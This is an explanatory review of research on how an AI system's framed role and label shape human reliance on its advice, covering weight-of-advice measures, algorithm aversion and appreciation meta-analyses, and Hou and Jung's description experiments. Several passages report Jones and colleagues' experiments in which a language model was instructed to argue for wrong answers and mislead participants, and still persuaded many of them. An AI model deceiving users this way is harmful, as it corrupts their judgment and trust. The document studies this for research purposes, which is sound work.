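# How the framed role of an AI system changes its influence over human judgment

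## What is an AI system's framed role, and how is influence measured?

An AI system's framed role is the part that a designer, employer or experimenter presents it as playing in someone else's judgment. They can present the same model as a source of recommendations, a filter on what a person reads, a colleague, or a system whose decision stands unless somebody objects. Research on the subject draws on the psychology of advice-taking, human-computer interaction and, more recently, experiments that test whether chatbots can change political and factual beliefs. Much of the earlier research was on whether people follow an algorithm less than an equally good human (algorithm aversion) or more (algorithm appreciation). The question of role is broader, because a presentation can change more than whether advice is labeled "AI".

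Suppose a town is setting next year's budget for playground repairs, and an AI system writes a short text proposing to spend $60,000 because inspectors found worn surfacing at four sites and delay will raise the cost. The AI is an adviser if the finance officer reads the text under the heading "AI recommendation" and then enters a figure. It is a curator if it ranks a dozen spending proposals for the officer, with this one at the top, but does not openly recommend any. It is a peer if the text arrives in the team's chat from "your AI teammate" as a draft for comment. It is the decision-maker if the $60,000 is already in the budget and takes effect on Friday unless the officer changes it.

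The sum and the reasons are identical in all four versions. To find out whether the town ends up spending the same amount, a researcher needs to describe exactly what differs between the versions and measure how much each one influenced the officer.

### Label, task and authority

A role has three parts. The label is what the AI is called, such as "assistant", "expert system" or "teammate". The task is what it does in the work, such as recommending, ranking, drafting or answering questions. Authority is who has the final say. The adviser and peer versions of the playground budget could differ only in label, if the officer reads the same text in the same window and still types in the figure. The curator version changes the task. The decision-maker version changes authority, because an officer who does nothing now approves $60,000, whereas doing nothing in the adviser version leaves the line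 blank.

Studies rarely make such clean comparisons, and the role a study names may not match the task it gives the AI system. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) put ChatGPT-4 into a university quiz application as an "AI learning peer", replacing the human peers students had worked with for the previous eight weeks. Despite the label, the system's task was much closer to an adviser's. Students typed questions about a quiz problem, the system answered, and the students decided what to submit. The researchers found low reliance overall, but they did not test the effect of the label, and citing the result as evidence about AI colleagues would overlook the task.

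The effect of a label can also be hard to separate from the effect of the material. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people played an online game in which they forecast figures for a city, such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They received numerical advice labelled as coming from a municipal AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers had fixed all the numbers beforehand, so only the labels were supposed to matter. But every participant met the sources in the same order and on different forecasting problems. As Liu and Sinchaisri point out, a difference between "municipal AI" and "human expert" could therefore come from the label, the problem or practice.

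In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of the label. They randomly split online participants into two groups and gave both the same advice, with the same statement that its source was 80% accurate. One group read that the advice came from people and saw a small icon of a person, while the other read that it came from an AI and saw an icon of a computer. In both groups the advice was the average answer of about 50 earlier human participants, so the quality and style of machine output could not affect the comparison.

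In one experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did the reverse. They called both a language model and a human participant "an advisor" and let each argue in its own words. Participants ended up with the model's answer on 83% of trials and with the human's on 65%. Because the label was the same, the gap mostly reflects what the two advisors wrote (the model's messages were about four times as long), though 94% of the people who talked to the model guessed that it was an AI. Both designs compare "AI" with "human", but they answer different questions.

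Researchers vary authority less than any other part of the framed role. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found three ways of scoring the results, all of which assume that the person makes the final decision. The standard measures are therefore built around the AI as an adviser, and they fit other roles less well.

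### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of those measures come from the judge-advisor experiment, which psychologists devised to study advice between people. The participant, called the judge, first works on a problem alone and records an estimate. The participant then sees the advice and gives a second estimate, which can be the same as the first. The change between the two estimates is the measure of influence. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used this sequence. Four experiments, some of which also used the sequence, showed the advice together with the problem, which leaves no earlier answer to compare with.

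In Vodrahalli and colleagues' version, participants judged 32 items of one kind, such as which of two art periods a painting belonged to or whether an online comment was sarcastic. They answered on a slider that ran from "definitely" one option to "definitely" the other, saw the advice on the same scale, and then set the slider again. Their bonus depended on both answers, which gave them a reason to take the first one seriously. They received no feedback on who had been right. In other experiments, participants give a yes or no answer and a confidence rating. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used that format and, to check that participants had read the AI's explanation, made them pick out the features it had highlighted before they could answer again.

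For numerical estimates the usual score is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the finance officer first thinks $40,000 is right, reads the AI's figure of $60,000 and settles on $50,000. In thousands, that is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5: the officer has covered half the distance to the advice. A score of 0 means that the officer did not move, and 1 means full adoption. A negative score means a move away from the advice, and a score above 1 means that the officer went past it. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix. By that version the officer would score 2, and someone who moved less would score higher still.)

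The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. If an officer had already written down $60,000 and the AI recommends the same figure, the denominator is zero, although the AI's agreement may well have made the officer more certain. When the advice is close to the first estimate, a small change can produce a large score. With a first estimate of 59, advice of 60 and a final figure of 62, the score is 3. Researchers handle these problems by dropping cases or trimming scores. Vodrahalli and colleagues capped scores at 5 in either direction and noted that a cap of 1 is more usual. For one of their summaries, Liu and Sinchaisri dropped rounds where the gap was under five units and trimmed the remaining scores to between 0 and 1.

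The method of averaging can reverse a finding. When Liu and Sinchaisri pooled all the rounds for each source and fitted a single weight, the municipal AI came first with 0.65, and the personal AI and the human expert tied at 0.55. When they computed a score for each round and averaged within and then across participants, the municipal AI came last with 0.38, behind the personal AI at 0.41 and the human expert at 0.44. The results differ because pooling gives more weight to rounds with a large gap between the first estimate and the advice. For example, a person who ignores advice 10 units away and moves 80 units towards advice 100 units away has an average weight of 0.4 but a pooled weight of about 0.79. Neither ranking is secure, since the pooled estimates have wide, overlapping margins of error and none of the differences between the averaged scores was statistically significant.

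The same average can also come from very different individual responses. A mean of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moves halfway toward the advice, or from one in which half the people adopt it and half ignore it. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore measured whether people used the advice separately from how far they moved. Depending on the task and the label, participants shifted the slider by more than the width of its knob in only 34% to 54.5% of cases. The label affected how often participants changed their answer, but when they did, the researchers detected no difference between "AI" and "human" advice in how far they moved.

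Experiments also differ from ordinary use in that they put the advice on the screen. Liu and Sinchaisri tested what happens when people have to fetch it. In ten rounds of their game, participants could see the personal AI's forecast only by typing in a code against the clock, and 20 of the 69 never did. Weight of advice cannot measure the AI's influence on those people. It also requires a first estimate, which people do not always have. Zheng and colleagues observe that a student may turn to the AI precisely because they have no answer yet. The researchers instead scored conversations on whether the AI's response was correct, whether it addressed the student's question, whether the student followed it, and whether the submitted answer was right.

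### Over-reliance, under-reliance and good judgment

Many decisions, such as whether the officer approves a contractor, have no distance to measure. For these, researchers use the switching rate, which is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the person changed their decision to agree with it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formula under the name "switch fraction". The rate counts only disagreements because a person who reaches the same answer as the AI unaided has agreed with it without relying on it.

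Reliance in this sense is behaviour that follows the AI's output, right or wrong. To judge whether relying on the AI was a good idea, one needs to know who was correct. When the person and the AI initially disagree on a two-way choice, there are four informative combinations of who was correct and whether the person followed the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines them much as follows.

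| Person's first decision | AI advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |

An older convention, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, measures reliance using only the advice and the final decision. It counts a person as over-relying if they start out wrong, receive wrong advice and stay wrong. The table excludes these cases because nothing shows that the AI influenced the decision. Two papers can therefore report different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

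Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong. Researchers usually measure it with two ratios: the share of correct advice that people accept after starting out wrong, and the share of incorrect advice that they reject after starting out right. People with the same switching rate can differ on both. For example, suppose two officers each disagree with the AI 100 times, and the AI is right in 60 of those cases and the officer in 40. The first officer switches to the AI's answer in 45 of the cases where it is right and 20 where it is wrong. The second switches in 55 and 10. Both have a switching rate of 65%, but the first makes 65 correct decisions and the second makes 85.

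*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI, and separates it from the person's ability to tell one situation from another. Experiments on explanations show why this separation matters. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the effect on people's willingness to follow advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. The gain may not reflect better judgment, because any general rise in compliance produces a gain of this kind when the adviser is right more often than not. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations led people to accept more correct advice than feature-based explanations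 did, but made them worse at resisting incorrect advice than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates had wide margins of error.

Roles also need this caution. If calling the AI a "teammate" raises the switching rate, the officer may have become better at recognising good advice or merely more compliant. Researchers can distinguish the two only by counting right and wrong cases, which requires a correct answer. Whether the town ought to spend $60,000 on playgrounds depends partly on what its residents value, so for questions like that researchers can measure the AI's influence but not whether it made the officer's judgment better or worse.

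### Trust and behaviour

Asking people how far they trust an AI is much easier than observing whether they follow its advice, but trust and reliance are only loosely related. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses a definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, while reliance concerns whether people act on that party's advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between participants' stated reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations was 0.425, so their questionnaire answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

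In a starker case, Jones and colleagues had participants discuss five science and reasoning questions with a language model. In one condition, the model argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the screen revealed the correct answer every time. Participants still ended up with the model's answer 61% of the time in the fifth conversation. Afterwards, they rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 out of 7. The fifth question was one on which the participant had been especially unsure, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The excess over chance was still statistically clear.

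In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who had compared explanations from humans and from AI. The students considered teaching assistants more credible but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI but used it because it was private and always available. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option", one explained. Eight interviews cannot establish how common this is, and they record what students said about their habits, not what they did. They do suggest that the correlation is weak because trust depends on competence, while use also depends on convenience and embarrassment.

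A result about "reliance" may come from a questionnaire. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a chatbot with a dashboard for industrial decisions, measures "intended reliance", meaning participants' stated willingness to rely on the system in later tasks. This measure cannot substitute for a switching rate.

### Belief change

In persuasion experiments, by contrast, the AI argues for a position, often at length, and there may be no correct answer or single number for people to move towards. The usual measure is agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), before and after the conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants in Britain rated political statements this way. The AI's effect was the difference in average final opinion between people it had tried to persuade and a control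 group who had no such conversation. If the first group ends at 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. People do not always give the same answer twice, and without a control group this ordinary drift could be mistaken for persuasion.

Studies that report "persuasion" differ in the scales they use and in how they score changes. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, lists some studies that use percentages and others that use a scale from 1 to 7, on which a single step is worth about 17 points out of 100. Some compare groups, while others compare each person's answer with their earlier one. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) measures persuasion as moderation. It scores movement towards the midpoint of 50 as positive, so a shift from 80 to 70 counts as +10 and a shift from 80 to 90 as −10.

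Jones and colleagues adapted the idea to questions with two possible answers. Their scale runs from complete confidence in the opposite answer (−100) to complete confidence in the AI's answer (+100), and they halve the change to make it comparable with other work. Someone who starts out 30% confident in the opposite answer and finishes 60% confident in the AI's has moved 90 points, which counts as 45. They recorded average shifts as high as 48 points, compared with roughly 5 to 15 in typical persuasion studies. Part of the difference is that the model always opposed the participant's answer in those conversations, which left more room for change than if they had already agreed. A person who already agrees with the AI at 95 can rise by only 5. Participants also had no financial stake in answering correctly, and the questions were factual ones that few people feel strongly about.

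Jones and colleagues think their instructions may also have raised reliance from the outset by introducing the model as a neutral "advisor". Other studies have cast the model as a debater, but none of these four experiments did, so it is unknown how many of the 48 points are due to the advisor role.

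## Do people discount or favour advice because it comes from an AI?

Studies have found both. A 2015 paper popularised the idea of algorithm aversion, and a 2019 paper reported algorithm appreciation. Reviews that pool hundreds of results now find a small average preference for humans, but individual results vary so widely that the average predicts little about any particular case. Some of the variation comes from which human the AI is compared with and whether people have seen the AI make mistakes.

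### Two findings that seemed to conflict

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that simple statistical formulas usually forecast better than experts. A review of 136 studies on human health and behaviour put the formulas' advantage at about 10% on average. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked why people so often stick with human judgment anyway. They suspected that people give up on a formula after seeing it make a mistake.

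In their first study, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how real MBA students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model built from past students' data predicted the same rankings. Before the main task, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw how each turned out, some saw the model's forecasts and the outcomes, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would set their pay for all of the next ten students. They earned a dollar for each forecast from the chosen source that was within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

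In studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model's forecasts earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This held even among people who had seen it outperform them, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that tested this. Seeing a human's errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human. The same pattern appeared when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts. It also appeared, though more weakly, in a task where people ranked US states by airline passengers and made errors nearly twice as large as the model's. In the largest study, with 1,036 people, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to forecast perfectly. Of these, 55% bet on the model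 if they had seen its results and 63% if they had not.

That study also hints at the mechanism. Participants with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17 right. The true figures were about 6 and 2. Among people who had seen results, both expectations were about half as high. Confidence in the model was lower too, at 3.34 on a five-point scale instead of 3.75. People who had seen their own results had apparently noticed their errors, but they were almost as confident in themselves as those who had not seen theirs (2.78 and 2.92). One reason may be that participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which would make human errors seem unlikely to recur.

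Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used the judge-advisor sequence to study people who had seen no errors. All the advice was an average of earlier participants' answers. Because averaging is a simple algorithm, the researchers could truthfully attribute the same number either to an algorithm or to other people.

| What participants estimated | Number of participants | Weight of advice from "an algorithm" | Weight of advice from "people" |
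|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Next week's chart positions of pop songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How attractive and funny one person would find another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

In the playground example, a finance officer who first thought of $40,000 and then read advice to spend $60,000 would settle on $49,000 using the first row's weight for "algorithm" advice, and $46,000 using its weight for advice from "people". Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, with a chance of a $100 bonus for accuracy. On average, they predicted a gap similar in size to the one observed, but in favour of human advice.

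The preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgment. In an experiment using the airline task from the 2015 paper, 403 people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of those choosing between it and another participant, but by only 66% of those choosing between it and themselves. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both cases, but participants thought more highly of their own estimates than of a stranger's. Studies that ask people to choose between an algorithm and themselves therefore partly measure how attached people are to their own opinions.

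Experts responded differently again. Logg and colleagues gave 301 online participants and 70 US national security professionals the photograph task and three forecasting questions, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm, while the professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. As a result, the professionals forecast less accurately than the online participants when both received algorithmic advice. The two groups also differed in age, sex and probably many other ways, so expertise may not fully explain the results. Still, a finance officer working on a budget is more like the professionals than like someone guessing weights online, so a label may matter less to that officer than the table suggests.

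The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the 2015 studies who had not yet seen any forecasts either preferred the model or were indifferent. Aversion appeared after participants saw the model make errors. Later authors nonetheless cited the 2015 paper as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general.

People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still underuse it. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues offered advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that combined the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the algorithm more weight (0.34 against 0.24). But ideally they would have moved about halfway towards the one person's estimate and all the way to the combined one, so they underused the algorithm's advice more than the person's.

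### A small average and a wide spread

Reviews combine experiments like these by converting each result to a common unit, Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. In Logg and colleagues' photograph experiment, the two weights differed by 0.15 and the standard deviation was about 0.36, which gives a d of 0.42. The reviews below subtract the human's score from the AI's, so a negative d means people preferred the human.

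Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found an average d of −0.21. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who dealt with a human would respond more favourably than a randomly chosen person who dealt with an AI about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With the spread of scores in the photograph experiment, a d of −0.21 would lower the weight of advice by about 0.08, and the finance officer would move $1,500 less towards the advice. This conversion only illustrates the size of the effect, because most of the pooled outcomes are ratings and stated intentions that don't involve advice.

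The effect varies greatly between studies. *Descriptive Statistics*, the published output of the analysis, gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.29 to −0.14 for the average effect, so the average is fairly well established. The prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new study of this kind would fall, runs from −1.20 to 0.78. A new experiment could therefore find strong aversion or strong appreciation and still be consistent with the review.

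People's preference depends heavily on which human the AI is compared with. In 355 of the 440 effects, the human was an expert, and the average effect was −0.27. When the human was not an expert, the average was 0.01, or almost no preference. Much of the aversion to AI recorded in the literature could therefore be a reasonable preference for expertise. This difference also helps explain why Logg and colleagues found appreciation, since their human advisers were ordinary participants in earlier studies.

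Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, proposed that people prefer an AI only when they think it more capable than a human at the task and see no need for the response to be tailored to an individual. Their review of 442 effect sizes, from 163 studies and 82,078 people, found that people favoured the AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27). Otherwise they favoured the human (d = −0.50), which is about 64% to 36% in the random-pair comparison. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), an account of the research for general readers, gives fraud detection as an example of a task where people tend to accept AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as examples where they tend to resist it.

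The review's supplement, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, shows that seeming capable is not enough for an AI to be favoured. After the researchers removed eight outliers, the average effect was −0.43, indicating aversion, for tasks where the AI seemed capable but people wanted personal treatment. How analytical or emotional a task was did not predict appreciation, so the framework captures more than that distinction. The evidence still comes from comparing studies that differ in many ways, and no one randomly assigned people to think an AI capable. Even in the favourable category, the range that should contain 80% of true effects ran from −0.14 to 0.67, so some studies there would find mild aversion.

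The idea that the task determines whether people discount or favour AI advice predates this framework and appears in the title of Castelo, Bos and Lehmann's 2019 paper, *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, cite that paper among the evidence that people use an AI more when it appears better than humans at the task. The simpler idea that people accept algorithms for objective tasks and reject them for subjective ones has less support. Zehnle and colleagues' averages were −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants in Logg and colleagues' dating experiment favoured algorithmic advice even though the task was subjective, but they were predicting somebody else's taste and no algorithm was judging them. The field of application made a clearer difference. In *Descriptive Statistics*,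 the average is −0.12 for operations and management, −0.40 for social welfare and −0.45 for law and public safety.

The average effect was similar whether researchers called the AI an "algorithm", an "assistant" or a "system" (between −0.17 and −0.24), but it was much more negative for robots (−0.83). Qin and colleagues found the reverse, with appreciation stronger for robots than for software. The robot average of −0.83 rests on only 13 effects, and the disagreement is a reason to be wary of both findings.

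Aversion has also weakened over time. Zehnle and colleagues' average was −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 on, and in the later period people's judgments of competence and performance no longer favoured humans. Li and colleagues also found that acceptance rose over time. They pooled 287 effect sizes from about 119,000 people and found an overall d of −0.15. These reviews probably share many of their studies, so they are not independent confirmations. The newest study in Zehnle and colleagues' data dates from 2023 and the newest in Qin and colleagues' from 2022, so both reviews leave out almost everyone's experience of using a chatbot daily.

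Much of this pattern probably arises because people treat the label "AI" as a clue to how good the advice is. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets from judge-advisor experiments. Of the characteristics it tested, only cues to the quality of the advice independently predicted how much weight people gave it. But perceived quality does not explain everything. If it did, people should clearly prefer the AI when it is described as performing better than the human. In studies that described the AI this way, Zehnle and colleagues still found an average of −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from no preference.

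If the label works as a clue, other information should be able to outweigh it. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) reviewed 32 experiments that tried to reduce algorithm aversion. The interventions shifted responses by an average of 0.23, in units nearly equivalent to d. Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55. That is more than twice the average aversion in Zehnle and colleagues' review, though the interventions may have targeted situations where aversion was unusually strong. Separate experiments have tested whether a description alone can reverse how much people follow an AI.

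### Rating advice and acting on it

In the meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people who had to accept or reject a recommendation generally preferred a human's to an AI's. The researchers call this a "human superiority effect". It was weaker when the decision felt psychologically distant, for example because it had little to do with the person's own life. People who only evaluated what a human or an AI had produced showed no significant preference.

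This seems to contradict Logg and colleagues, whose participants had to revise their own answers, often with a prize at stake, and still gave more weight to the algorithm. Psychological distance may explain the difference, since misjudging a stranger's weight has no consequences beyond a missed bonus, whereas a health plan affects the person who signs up for it. The human adviser may also differ, because people choosing a health plan are likely to imagine a professional.

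Other reviews only partly support the distinction between bystanders and decision-makers. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.27 of a standard deviation lower when studies measured behaviour instead of attitudes, after adjusting for other features of the studies. The unadjusted averages were −0.17 and −0.12, with no reliable difference between them. Zehnle and colleagues found slightly weaker aversion for behaviour, but that difference wasn't reliable either. Neither comparison exactly matches the one between bystanders and decision-makers, because a decision-maker may only be reporting an intention, and studies can also measure a bystander's behaviour, such as whether they share an article.

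The finance officer might rate an AI's budget memo as highly as a colleague's, but hesitate to act on it when that means committing $60,000 of public money. An experiment that collects only ratings would miss this hesitation.

### Reactions to an AI that keeps making mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the right answer after every forecast they reviewed. But people who consult an AI about a career or a diet may not learn for years, or ever, whether the advice was good. Jones and colleagues tested how much feedback matters by running their five-conversation experiment with and without it. They also compared the model that was wrong in the first four conversations with one that was right in all four.

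When participants received feedback, the model persuaded them in the fifth conversation 95% of the time if it had always been right before, and 61% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, participants had no way of checking the model's record, and it made almost no difference to how often they were persuaded (90% against 89%).

A third experiment, with 420 students, replaced the uncertain fifth question with one that participants had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, so the model had to talk them out of something they knew. With feedback, it succeeded 67% of the time after a perfect record and 21% after four errors. Without feedback, it succeeded 38% of the time after a perfect record and 48% after four errors, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the model's influence came from its arguments, as the overall success rate fell from 42% to 17% when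 a one-line hint naming the answer replaced the conversation.

Participants learned from feedback that the model was unreliable, but not why. In the first experiment, people who had encountered the always-wrong model rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the researchers had instructed it to mislead.

Jones and colleagues' last experiment, which always gave feedback, can be compared with the 2015 finding that people forgive humans more readily. In the final conversation, a language model with a perfect record persuaded participants 90% of the time, and one that had been right only half the time did so 55% of the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, which do not reliably differ. Errors therefore reduced the model's influence far more than the humans', as *Algorithm Aversion* would predict. But the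 humans had less influence to begin with, having persuaded only about half of the people who disagreed with them in the first conversation, compared with 83% for the model. Even after a mixed record, the model was at least as persuasive as the human advisers.

In this setting, errors reduced people's high reliance on the AI but did not make them turn to humans instead. One reason may be the form of the choice. Participants in 2015 had to choose the model or the human for the whole task, based only on past performance, and the model could produce only numbers. In the 2026 experiments, participants heard a new argument before each answer, and a fluent explanation may count for more than a poor record.

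### What comparisons with humans leave out

The reviews are relevant to choosing between an AI and a person. A town that has already bought the AI must instead decide whether to present it to the finance officer as an adviser, a teammate or something else. The difference in influence between an AI and a person does not show how much influence the AI has in each of these roles.

An AI's role can change how much people follow its advice without changing the gap between the weights they give to AI and human advice. Suppose officers give a weight of 0.40 to an AI adviser and 0.47 to a human adviser, but 0.20 to an AI teammate and 0.27 to a human teammate. The gap is 0.07 in both roles, but officers give the AI adviser twice as much weight as the AI teammate. An officer who starts at $40,000 and receives advice of $60,000 would end at $48,000 with the AI adviser and $44,000 with the AI teammate.

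The gap can also change while the AI's influence stays the same. Zehnle and colleagues' average is 0.01 when the AI is compared with a non-expert human and −0.27 when it is compared with an expert, but people may have responded to the AI in the same way in both sets of studies.

The reviews' subgroup averages also cannot show the effect of renaming a system, because the similar figures for "assistants" and "algorithms" come from different experiments, with different tasks, human comparators and dates. Li and colleagues come closer to testing role, because they classified each AI as one that advises or one that carries out decisions itself. After adjusting for the other features they recorded, they found that acceptance was about a third of a standard deviation lower for AIs that carry out decisions. Unrecorded differences between the studies could still explain this gap, and each score is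 relative to a human doing the same job.

A direct test of whether an AI's role changes its influence would randomly assign people to see the same AI output under different roles and compare what they do. It would need a human adviser only if the researcher also wanted to know whether the role matters more for an AI than for a person. It would need to measure behaviour under each role, because accepting an AI in a role is different from deferring to it. For example, an officer may object to an AI setting the playground budget and still leave its $60,000 figure unchanged.

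## Can the description of an AI alone reverse how much people follow it?

Experimenters can make people follow an AI more or less than a human by changing only how they introduce the two. In *Who is the Expert?*, Hou and Jung (2021) found algorithm appreciation in one experiment and algorithm aversion in the next, although participants did the same task and made the final decision in both. But at least half of that reversal seems to have come from describing the human differently. Changing the AI's description reliably changes what people believe about it, but has a smaller and less certain effect on how much they follow it.

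### Two introductions, opposite results

Hou and Jung first compared how earlier studies had described their humans and algorithms. In studies that found aversion to algorithms, the human was typically a physician, a financial expert or "a very well qualified person". In studies that found appreciation, the human was typically another participant. In one series of studies on moral decisions, people generally preferred a human to a computer system, but they preferred the system when it was described as having a 95% success rate and the human doctor 75%. There were exceptions, such as a study in which people preferred an ordinary "human driver" to an autonomous program. The studies also differed in their tasks and measures, so the comparison could only suggest that the descriptions caused the different results.

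Hou and Jung tested the idea by adapting the judge-advisor sequence. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants answered every question with a number from 0 to 100. Some questions were analytical, such as how long a line was. Others were about creativity, such as how many people out of 100 would find one painting more creative than another.

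Hou and Jung calculated each suggestion from the participant's own first answer by adding or subtracting a random number between 6 and 9. Someone who answered 40 might see 47 or 32, whether the suggestion supposedly came from a machine or a human. In most experiments of this kind, everyone instead sees the same advice, which is close to some people's first answers and far from others'. Hou and Jung's suggestions contained no information about the correct answer, so neither source could earn more trust by giving better advice. The sources differed only in their names, pictures and one-line descriptions.

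The two sources of advice in Experiment 1 were an AI with a name like "Galaxy II Artificial Intelligence System" and a fellow Mechanical Turk worker. Both were described as having "scored higher than most of the participants in a previous experiment". The average weight of advice was 0.57 for the AI and 0.45 for the worker.

Experiment 2 used new participants and now described the humans as a group of experts with years of experience in art education and creativity, and the machine as an algorithm that combined several Mechanical Turk workers' answers. This time the humans had more influence, with a weight of 0.58 compared with 0.45 for the algorithm.

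The experts had a clear advantage on the analytical questions but none on the creative ones, even though their stated experience was in art. Hou and Jung treated this difference as inconclusive because it was no longer statistically significant under a method better suited to their data. If the difference is real, being called experts may have mattered more than the field of their expertise.

### How much of the reversal came from the AI?

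Experiment 2 changed both descriptions at once, so it cannot show which change mattered. Participants gave the machine 0.12 less weight and the human 0.13 more than in Experiment 1, but the two experiments had different participants. Experiment 3 is more informative because Hou and Jung randomly assigned participants to one of three machine descriptions and one of three human descriptions, though it used only analytical questions.

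| Source | Description | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Scored higher than most earlier participants | 0.61 |
| Computer | Picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.56 |
| Algorithm | Combined several workers' answers | 0.51 |
| Group of experts | Had years of experience | 0.69 |
| Person | Picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.44 |
| Mechanical Turk worker | Scored higher than most earlier participants | 0.41 |

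Averaged across all the descriptions, machines scored 0.56 and humans 0.52, which is not a reliable difference. But a researcher would have reported appreciation after testing only the AI and the worker, or aversion after testing only the algorithm and the experts.

The human descriptions produced a much wider range of weights (0.28) than the machine descriptions (0.10). After Hou and Jung corrected for the number of comparisons, the only significant differences were between the experts and the other two human sources. The experiment is good evidence that the description of a human matters, but much weaker evidence for the description of an AI. If the groups were about equal in size, each machine description had around 43 participants. That gives the 0.10 difference between "AI" and "algorithm" a margin of error of about 0.14, so the true effect could be zero or nearly as large as the one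 for humans.

An experiment can favour one source even when it describes both in the same words. The AI and the worker had the same description, yet their weights differed by 0.20. Hou and Jung point out that nouns such as "AI", "computer" and "person" already imply some level of competence, and that a word like "training" can mean different things for a machine and a human.

The results also come from a minority of the people who took part. Hou and Jung analysed 47 of 120 recruits in Experiment 1, 36 of 120 in Experiment 2 and 129 of 408 in Experiment 3. They excluded many recruits for failing the attention check, and others because their first answers were so near the end of the scale that the suggestion would have fallen outside it. They had published these rules in advance and expected, from a pilot study, that only about a third of recruits would pass.

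A third rule is more concerning because it removed people based on how they responded to the advice. It excluded anyone with a single weight below −0.5 or above 1.5. For example, if a suggestion was 6 points away and a participant moved 4 points in the opposite direction, the weight was −0.67 and the rule dropped all of that participant's answers. Hou and Jung introduced the rule because many people in the pilot had dragged the slider at random, but it would also remove people who deliberately moved away from advice they disliked. In the first two experiments everyone saw both kinds of source, so the exclusions could not have left one source with more compliant participants than the other. But they could have hidden strong rejection of either source.

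### Perceived expertise as an explanation

Hou and Jung explain their results through expert power, a term from organisational psychology for the influence someone has because others think they know more. After each block of questions, participants rated the source on three seven-point items, and the researchers added the ratings together. In Experiment 1 the AI scored 15.4 and the human 12.4. In Experiment 2 the human experts scored 16.6 and the algorithm 13.2.

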